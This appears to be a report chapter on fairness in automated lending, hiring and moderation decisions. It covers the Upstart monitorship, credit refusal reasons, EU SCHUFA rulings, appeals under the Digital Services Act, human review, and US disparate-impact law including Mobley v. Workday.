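Upstart runs an online lending platform whose model uses data on borrowers' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this penalised graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the finding, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

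Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

The monitor found no evidence that any individual variable was a close proxy for race, but Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants'. It then searched for alternative models by removing variables and changing the model's settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of these alternatives with the original model.

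| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error, in points | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Black applicants' approval ratio | Improved | At least 0.9 |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit estimates assume that the original model's predictions were exactly right, which the monitor knew was false. Upstart itself would have earned more, because it earns a fee on each loan. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced the original model before the analysis was finished.

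Upstart and the monitor never agreed on how much accuracy an alternative model could lose. The monitor estimated how much the original model's average error would vary by chance, which was 10 points either way, and accepted any alternative within that range. Upstart compared the original and the alternative directly on the same loans.

These methods can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the original model's error on five batches of loans is 100, 130, 90, 120 and 110 points, and the alternative's is five points higher on every batch. The original averages 110, with a chance variation (standard error) of about seven points. The alternative averages 115, which is within that variation, so the monitor would accept it. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on every batch.

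Upstart's method is better at detecting a real difference. The monitor replies that a real difference can be too small to matter, and one of its tests supports this. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the monitor had used some later data to decide which variables to remove, so the test wasn't completely fair.

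The monitor's range is also a poor measure of what matters to a business, because it depends on how much testing the company does. With 15 batches instead of five, the range would have shrunk to about five points. A limit on lost profit, agreed in advance, would be easier to defend.

Upstart and the monitor still disagreed when the project ended in March 2024. By then, Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's approval ratio falls below 0.9, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The monitor warned that a company that insists on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because developers have already tuned the original model to do well on the chosen measure. Upstart said its stricter standard could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not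 verify this.

### Using race or sex in the search

To search for a model with a smaller gap between groups, developers need to record or estimate which group each person belongs to, and using that information can itself create a legal risk. The risk is greatest if a person's group changes the decision about them, as when a lender sets a lower threshold for Black applicants. It is smaller if developers train many models without using race and then compare their results by race, as Laufer and colleagues did in their simple search.

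A fairness penalty falls in between. Upstart uses a version called adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities in the first model's predictions and provides feedback that reduces them. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's race as an input, but race has influenced its formula. A cautious company could start by dropping variables and retraining, and use a penalty only if those fail.

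### Better data about borrowers

Searching for a better model can't make up for data that nobody collected. Credit scores are less accurate for poorer borrowers because their credit files contain little history, and Blattner and Nelson found that reweighting the data and training separate models hardly improved accuracy. Cash-flow data, which records money entering and leaving a bank account, can supply some of the missing information. Two applicants with no credit history look identical to a credit bureau, but their bank statements may show that one has paid rent on time for two years and the other has been overdrawn nine times.

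The research organisation FinRegLab tested cash-flow data from six non-bank lenders in 2019 and found that the data generally predicted default about as well as traditional credit scores. The test covered people who had already received loans, so it is weaker evidence about people whom lenders refuse.

In 2021 Fannie Mae began using its underwriting software to identify a year of rent payments in applicants' bank statements, with the applicants' permission. It had examined a sample of applicants who hadn't recently owned a home and whom the software had not recommended for approval. Counting their rent payments could have changed the result for 17% of them. That is a large potential gain in access, but the estimate doesn't show how many of those applicants would have repaid their loans.

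More data can increase approvals without closing the gap between groups. Upstart reported that its model, which used education and employment data, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, and the CFPB published the results in 2019. A monitor later still found a racial gap in approvals.

Collecting bank statements poses a considerable privacy risk. A year of statements can reveal a person's religion, medical treatment and political donations, some of which could also act as proxies for race. The lender could reduce the risk by keeping only a few figures calculated from the statements, such as monthly income and the lowest balance. Asking for consent protects applicants less than it seems to, because if those with good records share their statements, the lender may start to treat a refusal as a bad sign.

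### Better targets and labels in hiring and moderation

For an employer, the most valuable change is often to the target, meaning the outcome the model is trained to predict. A model trained on past hiring decisions learns to copy managers' choices, whereas one trained on job performance is at least designed to predict what the employer needs. The evidence for this is limited because Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small number of the employees in their study.

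Using a scored test to screen job applicants may not reduce minority hiring. David Autor and David Scarborough reported in 2008 on a US retailer that introduced a computer-scored personality test in its 1,363 shops. Minority applicants scored lower on average, but the shops hired about the same proportion of them as before, and new employees stayed roughly 10% longer. The test replaced informal screening for low-paid shop jobs, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

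Performance records need checking too. If a manager gives women the worst sales territories, a model trained on sales will learn that women sell less. The employer should compare people who had similar opportunities, use more than one measure, and test some rejected applicants.

In moderation, the equivalent remedy is to have speakers of a dialect label the training posts. The main evidence is the experiment by Sap and colleagues on English-language tweets. It showed that better instructions can reduce biased labelling, but it did not test a classifier retrained on the new labels. A platform could run that test by having Palestinian Arabic speakers relabel a set of posts, retraining the classifier on them, and asking different speakers to check its removals.

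Separate thresholds for each language are quicker to introduce but involve a harder choice. Suppose a classifier catches 600 of 1,000 harmful posts in Tigrinya at a threshold of 0.9, with a precision of 70%. At 0.97 it catches 400, with a precision of 90%. The higher threshold keeps up about 213 more legitimate posts, but also 200 more harmful ones. During a war, the harm from those 200 posts may outweigh the benefit of keeping the legitimate ones.

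Lowering the threshold for removing content in one region, as Meta reportedly did for comments from the Palestinian territories, makes wrongful removals more likely. Platforms should therefore publish precision and recall by language whenever they change a threshold.

### When a fairer model doesn't change the outcome

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) makes the more basic objection that a model's statistics are at best loosely related to what happens to people. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for deciding bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, mainly because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Searching for a fairer score would not have changed how the judges responded to it.

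Narayanan also argues that the focus on bias lets sellers of hiring tools avoid the more awkward question of whether their tools predict job performance, because they advertise bias audits but have not allowed independent tests of those predictions. One tool gave an applicant a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a video interview. Narrowing the gap between men's and women's scores would not make that tool any better at choosing employees.

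Narayanan is right that a better result on test data is not enough, and that deciding how far a company should go to offset social inequality is partly a political question. But the objection is weaker where a model makes most of the decision. In Upstart's case, the monitor attributed the gap in approvals mainly to the model, not to the banks' criteria, so changing the model would probably have changed who got a loan.

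A company can check this by using the new model on a random half of applicants and comparing the final decisions for the two halves. Suppose the new model raises the share of women on an employer's shortlists from 30% to 40%, but women still receive only 30% of the job offers. The employer then needs to examine its interviews, because further changes to the model are unlikely to help.

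## Reasons, appeals and human review

Even a well-chosen model will turn away some reliable borrowers and remove some legitimate posts. The people affected can get such a mistake corrected only if they learn why it happened and can reach someone with the power to change the decision.

### How lenders find their reasons

A US lender that refuses someone credit normally has 30 days to tell them, and must either give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them. It can't just say the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary on these rules suggests two ways to find the reasons in a points-based scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. In this invented case, the applicant needed 300 points and got 260.

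| | Applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 130 | 170 | 140 |
| Card balances | 60 | 85 | 80 |
| Length of history | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 35 | 30 |
| Total | 260 | 345 | 305 |

This applicant lost the most points on payment history (40) when compared with all applicants. When compared with those who just passed, the biggest shortfall was on card balances (20), and payment history came third. A notice based on either comparison would be lawful, but the one that lists card balances first is more useful if the applicant could earn the missing 40 points by paying off the card.

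Reasons are harder to extract from a machine-learning model, because the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model starts from a 5% risk of default, adds four percentage points for a recent late payment, and adds six if the applicant has both a nearly full card and a short credit history. An applicant with all three has a 15% risk, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. Shapley values, a popular method, average the difference each factor makes over every order in which the factors could be added. The method assigns four points to the late payment and three to each of the others, so the late payment becomes the main reason. But the lender would still refuse the applicant without the late payment, because the risk would be 11%. Paying down the card would cut the risk to 9%, which is below the lender's limit.

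A lender should work out what would have changed the decision, as well as which factor contributed most. A good refusal notice can help someone spot a debt that isn't theirs, but it can't show them that the lender wrongly refuses more women than men.

### Two European rulings on credit scores

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people. In case C-634/21, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving their SCHUFA score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, saying that the details were a trade secret and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

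The ruling matters because EU data protection law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects only in limited circumstances, such as when a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), explains that the person can then ask for a human review, give their side and contest the result. Without the ruling, a bank could have said it didn't know how the score worked, while the credit bureau said it hadn't decided anything.

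In February 2025 the court decided case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might be. In the example above, the lender could say that paying down the card would have brought the risk below 10%. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

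### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA launched a simpler score on 17 March 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* (2026). It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, whereas the old method used about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. On the criterion for payment problems, someone with none recorded gets 264 points, and someone who has only just settled one gets 100. People can now add up their own points, and SCHUFA says they and companies see the same score for the first time.

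Borrowers may still be refused because of a score they haven't seen. The credit bureau SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25% of the companies that used its older industry scores have switched to the new one. It expects about half to have done so by the end of 2026 and has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch.

vzbv studied complaints that consumers made to advice centres between March and May 2026. One person with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts scored only 695. Another wanted to correct the record of how long they had lived at their address, and SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that they would have to pay for. Others objected to losing points for moving home or switching to a cheaper provider. Advisers picked out these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common such problems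 are.

The complaints do show that a transparent formula doesn't explain why its criteria matter. A 22-year-old can now see that a short credit history lowers their score, but not whether people with short histories default more often. SCHUFA could answer that by publishing default rates for each criterion. vzbv expected a new section of Germany's data protection law, due to apply from November 2026, to set stricter requirements for transparency and for the data that scores may use.

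### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to give users a statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account. Users can complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use software alone to decide complaints. They can also take the dispute to an independent body. Someone who reported a harmful post can use the same procedures if the platform leaves it up.

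The ban on leaving complaints to software is becoming more important. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025) reports that companies have begun using language models to help manage appeals and draft notices to users. If a model writes a plausible reason after another system has made the decision, the user may argue against a reason that played no part in that decision.

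*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures in the law's first two years, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Those platforms reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million contested decisions, and their rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. The total excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not publish the outcomes.

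### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a platform's own measure of its error rate. But the reversal rate can differ greatly from the actual error rate, because few people appeal and those who do aren't typical. The table compares two invented platforms that decide every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
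|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Appeals against wrongful removals | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 9,500 | 8,000 |
| Reversal rate | 34% | 20% |
| Share of removals that were wrong | 5% | 20% |

Platform B makes four times as many mistakes as platform A but has the lower reversal rate, because only 1% of its wronged users appeal, compared with 10% of platform A's. Platform B's users may not know that they can appeal, or may have given up on appealing.

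Real appeals reviewers also make mistakes. YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that its original decisions were good, that its reviewers seldom admit errors, or that many of its users file hopeless appeals. YouTube reported about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in those six months, which supports the last explanation if YouTube judged the complaints correctly. If it didn't, the suspensions kept people with good cases from being heard. Only a random sample of all removals, checked by independent reviewers, would give the error rate.

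An overall reversal rate can also hide what happens to people who report harm. The German organisation HateAid tested how platforms handled illegal content that it reported. Its complaints about platforms' refusals to act succeeded 24% of the time in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026). Even after HateAid had used every available remedy, only 57% of the content came down.

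### Outside dispute bodies

Few users take their case to an outside body. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of those that reached a decision, which may indicate serious problems with their moderation.

The 85.5% figure probably has more to do with missing evidence than with bad moderation. The *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, covers 10,285 decisions about social media. In 7,378 of them, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. If those defaults count as wins, users won 88% of their cases. When the centre could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time (52% for posts the platform had removed and 63% for posts it had left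 up).

People who lose a whole account have the least chance of a proper review. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts but received the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that had led to the suspension. The centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it could review.

Users who win a dispute don't necessarily get their account or post restored, because the decisions aren't binding. At User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, TikTok handled content in line with the body's conclusion in nearly 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% of those against Meta. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights. The body has an interest in platforms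 following its decisions, but the gap between the two companies is too large to dismiss.

### Enforcement against Meta and X

In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not give reasons or supply evidence when they appealed Meta's moderation decisions. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta must also let users reach its form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of between 11 and 20.

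Three days later the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), Meta did too little to detect fake accounts that posted such ads in bulk, and users lacked adequate tools to report them. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

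The European Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaking transparency rules, partly because its blue checkmarks could mislead users. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), but X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). The Commission is separately investigating Grok, X's chatbot, which users used to produce sexualised images of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that if regulators can't enforce the law in this case, they have little hope of doing so for more disputed kinds of harm.

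### Appeals outside the EU

Meta's Oversight Board accepts appeals from users around the world. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. The board decides only a few dozen cases a year, so almost nobody who appeals to it gets a ruling. It can do the most good when one case exposes a mistake that affects many people, as with the Colombian cartoon that Meta's software kept removing.

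By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). A response can be a refusal, so that number doesn't measure the board's influence. But Meta did follow the board's advice to make its notices more specific when it removed posts after government reports. The board first considered Meta's approach to disabling accounts in the second half of 2025, about five years after it began work. The board also can't stop Meta from changing its rules. In April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing January's rule changes hastily and departing from its regular procedure, but the changes were already in force.

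In July 2026 EFF wrote, without giving figures, that according to researchers in the Arabic-speaking region, paths to remedy had "all but collapsed". This could be true despite the millions of reversals in Europe, because someone in Baghdad or Gaza has no rights under the DSA. Meta could help settle the question by publishing the number of appeals, the waiting times and the outcomes for each country and language. EFF wants users to be able to add context and humans to decide appeals promptly.

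### Do reviewers correct a biased recommendation?

A person who makes the final decision may not catch the software's mistakes. Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs of similar quality whose names and group memberships suggested the applicant's race. In some of the 1,526 scenarios, participants had no AI recommendation. In the others, a simulated AI either treated the racial groups equally or favoured one.

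In one experiment, participants chose applicants of each race at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) cites this result as a reason for caution when employers ask a language model for advice. But 90% was the highest rate, not the average. The applicants were also about equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse one. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have followed it if it had favoured a clearly weaker applicant.

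Biased AI recommendations are a problem even for employers who rely on human review, because bias is hardest to notice in a choice between similar applicants. Some study participants followed the biased recommendations even though they thought them poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations selected applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes 13% more often, a modest gain compared with the effect of the biased AI.

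Professional recruiters can become careless too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs with the help of AI. Those given the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those given the worse one. Human reviewers may therefore check a system less carefully when it makes fewer mistakes.

Human reviewers don't necessarily improve decisions by overruling the software more often. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used a test to rank applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Employees left sooner when they were hired by managers who overrode the test more often.

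### What makes a review real

Reviewers need enough time to look at each case. A moderator who decides 200 appeals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which may be enough to review a photo but not a 20-minute video.

They also need information that the model lacked. A second moderator who sees the same post but doesn't know the dialect will often repeat the first one's mistake. Meta's new text box could help because the user can explain that an apparent threat is a song lyric. Similarly, a refused borrower could send bank statements that show two years of rent payments.

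New information is useless if the reviewer isn't allowed to act on it. A loan officer who may never approve anyone with a score below 600 can only confirm those refusals. Formal authority isn't enough if managers treat every override as a mistake. Reviewers also need the expertise to disagree with the software, which the Home Office lacked when it cancelled students' visas based on voice recognition results.

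Reviewers may be less likely to copy a score if they are asked to make their own judgement before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think for themselves. In their experiment, 199 people used AI advice to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants disliked the most effective ones. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded their own view first agreed with the AI less often, even when it was right. An operator should therefore measure how much good advice its reviewers reject as well as how many errors they catch.

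Organizations can test reviewers by giving them cases with known answers. A lender, for example, could take old loans that borrowers repaid, label some of them "refuse", and mix them with loans that ended in default. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommended refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 50.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overridden | 45 | 5 |
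| Correct refusals overridden | 5 | 45 |
| Mistakes left after review | 60 | 140 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, so a lender that tracked only that rate would think them equally good. But Reviewer B does no better than someone picking cases at random, and leaves the lender with 40 more mistakes than if nobody had reviewed the refusals.

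## What the law requires and who is liable

A rejected applicant who gets no useful explanation and no real review can still go to court. In the United States, the most important legal theory for automated decisions is disparate impact, because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. The federal government has largely stopped enforcing it, so these cases depend increasingly on private plaintiffs and the states.

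### The three-step test

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where the employer required diplomas and aptitude tests for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

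Suppose a call centre uses a tool that deducts points for any career gap of more than six months. The centre receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and has staff records from before it introduced the tool.

| Rule | Men advanced | Women advanced | Ratio | Hires expected to leave within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct points for any long gap | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 20% |
| Ignore gaps | 530 | 480 | 0.91 | 26% |
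| Deduct points only for gaps in the past year | 515 | 445 | 0.86 | 21% |

The women can pass the first step because the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.91 when the employer removes the deduction. The employer has a reasonable answer at the second step, since ignoring gaps would increase staff turnover. But the last rule keeps nearly all of the reduction in turnover and advances 95 more women. The employer will probably lose if it refuses to adopt that rule without a good reason.

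Age cases are easier for employers to defend. Under the federal age discrimination law, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and an applicant can't win just by identifying a fairer alternative.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but it can change which cases the government brings. The EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, and has since voted to withdraw the guidelines behind the 0.8 warning level. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

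The CFPB went further and rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test", but since 21 July 2026 it has stated that the Act contains no such test. A lender that requires three years at the same address, and so turns away far more Black applicants than white ones, no longer has to justify the requirement under Regulation B. The rule still forbids lenders to use a neutral-looking criterion as a deliberate proxy for race or sex, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* points out. Proving intent usually takes emails or other internal documents, and a machine-learning model may pick up a proxy without anyone choosing it.

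The CFPB's main reason is that, in its view, the Act's wording does not provide for claims based on effects, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act. The consumer law group NCLC replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the credit law on the approach in *Griggs* and later amended it several times without rejecting the effects test. Both arguments have some force. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB, because the Act lacks the language that usually supports disparate impact. But the wording was probably not the CFPB's only motive. Its acting director, Russell Vought, presented the change as part of the administration's campaign against diversity policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

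The CFPB expects lenders to save money on compliance and perhaps pass some of the savings on to borrowers, but says it lacks the data to estimate how much. It also acknowledges that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it largely unchanged.

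Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, filed the first in Washington in May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. The plaintiffs first have to show that the rule harms them. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that a court dismissed an earlier case by the Alliance, over housing regulations, because it had not shown such harm. BLDS and SolasAI may find harm easier to show, since they sell fairness testing and can argue that lenders will now buy less of it. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed in October.

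### What lenders still have to do

Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but a repeal would not overturn the court's decision.

The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. Borrowers can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading of it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court has decisively settled the question. Lenders must still give reasons when they refuse credit.

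Several states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, have their own laws against practices with discriminatory effects. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That objection is fair when a lender sets a separate threshold for each race, but much weaker when a lender drops a variable that barely improves predictions.

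A lender may now decide that it is safer not to test its model for disparities. Venable expects some lenders outside the mortgage business to cut back on testing, partly because plaintiffs could use the results against them. People who lose out when a lender changes its model could also sue. Venable still advises against abandoning the tests, because state laws still apply and federal policy could change again.

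In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state said that Earnest's lending model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest also allegedly rejected some applicants automatically because of their immigration status. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to test its models and document how it uses them. The settlement doesn't establish that the model was unlawful, but it shows that a state can require this kind of testing without federal help.

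### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on hiring software is against a supplier, Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected for all of them. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, and the case now covers alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

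Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions. Federal law against job discrimination covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, so Mobley had to fit Workday into one of these categories. Workforce Bulletin reported that the EEOC filed a brief in 2024, before its change of policy, arguing that Workday was an employment agency. That July, Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument because Mobley had not shown that Workday finds workers for employers.

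She did allow Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' agent. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, she found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. If the law didn't cover this, employers could escape responsibility by outsourcing the decision.

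Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of a spreadsheet maker, which would have no part in an employer's decision to use a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains how this affects customers. The call centre would be responsible for a rule penalising career gaps if it had chosen that rule, but a supplier might also be liable if its AI had learned to penalise them. An employer should therefore record which features it switched on and which criteria it set.

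In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people have to join individually. The bar at this stage was low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The plaintiffs only had to plausibly allege a common policy, the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

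The plaintiffs won two important rulings in 2026. In March Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. Two federal appeals courts have ruled the opposite way, HR Dive (2026) reports, so the question could eventually reach the Supreme Court. On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California law even from people who lived outside the state and applied for jobs outside it, because Workday had allegedly run its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a disability claim alleging that the software treats things like career gaps as signs of illness, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly.

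The plaintiffs have had much less success getting evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and in July it found that Workday doesn't possess the data, even though Workday's servers store it. The court also ruled that Workday's bias tests of one feature were privileged, because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An employer that buys such a tool can't count on the supplier's tests to defend its own decisions.

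On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to reject the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to sue individually, and few people would do that over one rejected application. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. It also says plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not.

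The first is a strong argument against treating all these people as a group. The second has little bearing on whether the software discriminates, as a hypothetical comparison of interview rates shows.

| | Under 40 | 40 and over | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI feature off | 10% | 8% | 0.80 |
| AI feature on | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |

Most older applicants would hear nothing or get a rejection from both kinds of employer, even though the feature had cut their chances of an interview by a quarter. A better test would compare these rates at the same employers before and after they switched the feature on. The plaintiffs can't run this test now because the data they have obtained don't include applicants' ages.

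Lin is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. Workday denies the allegations, and no court has decided whether its tools discriminate.

### Eightfold and the right to see a report

In January 2026, two job applicants in California sued Eightfold AI, another supplier of hiring software, on claims that do not require proof of discrimination. They allege that Eightfold collected information about applicants from unverified sources and ranked them by their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent.

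Their theory is that these rankings are consumer reports, like the background checks that employers buy. If so, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to tell applicants about the report and get their permission. The employer must also give them a copy before rejecting them because of it, so that they can dispute errors. For deliberate violations, a court can award each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of financial loss, or $1 million to $10 million in total for 10,000 applicants.

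Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it relies on data that candidates share or its customers provide. A win for the plaintiffs would help applicants find out that software had ranked them and correct mistakes about their work history. But a score based on an accurate, properly disclosed report can still be biased.

### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but it does not have to cover age or disability.

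For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio, which the law calls the impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the share of each group that scored above the overall median and divides each share by the highest group's share. This median-based ratio can hide a larger gap among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 550 men and 450 women score above the median. The published ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 200, who include 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

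For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or is ignoring the law.

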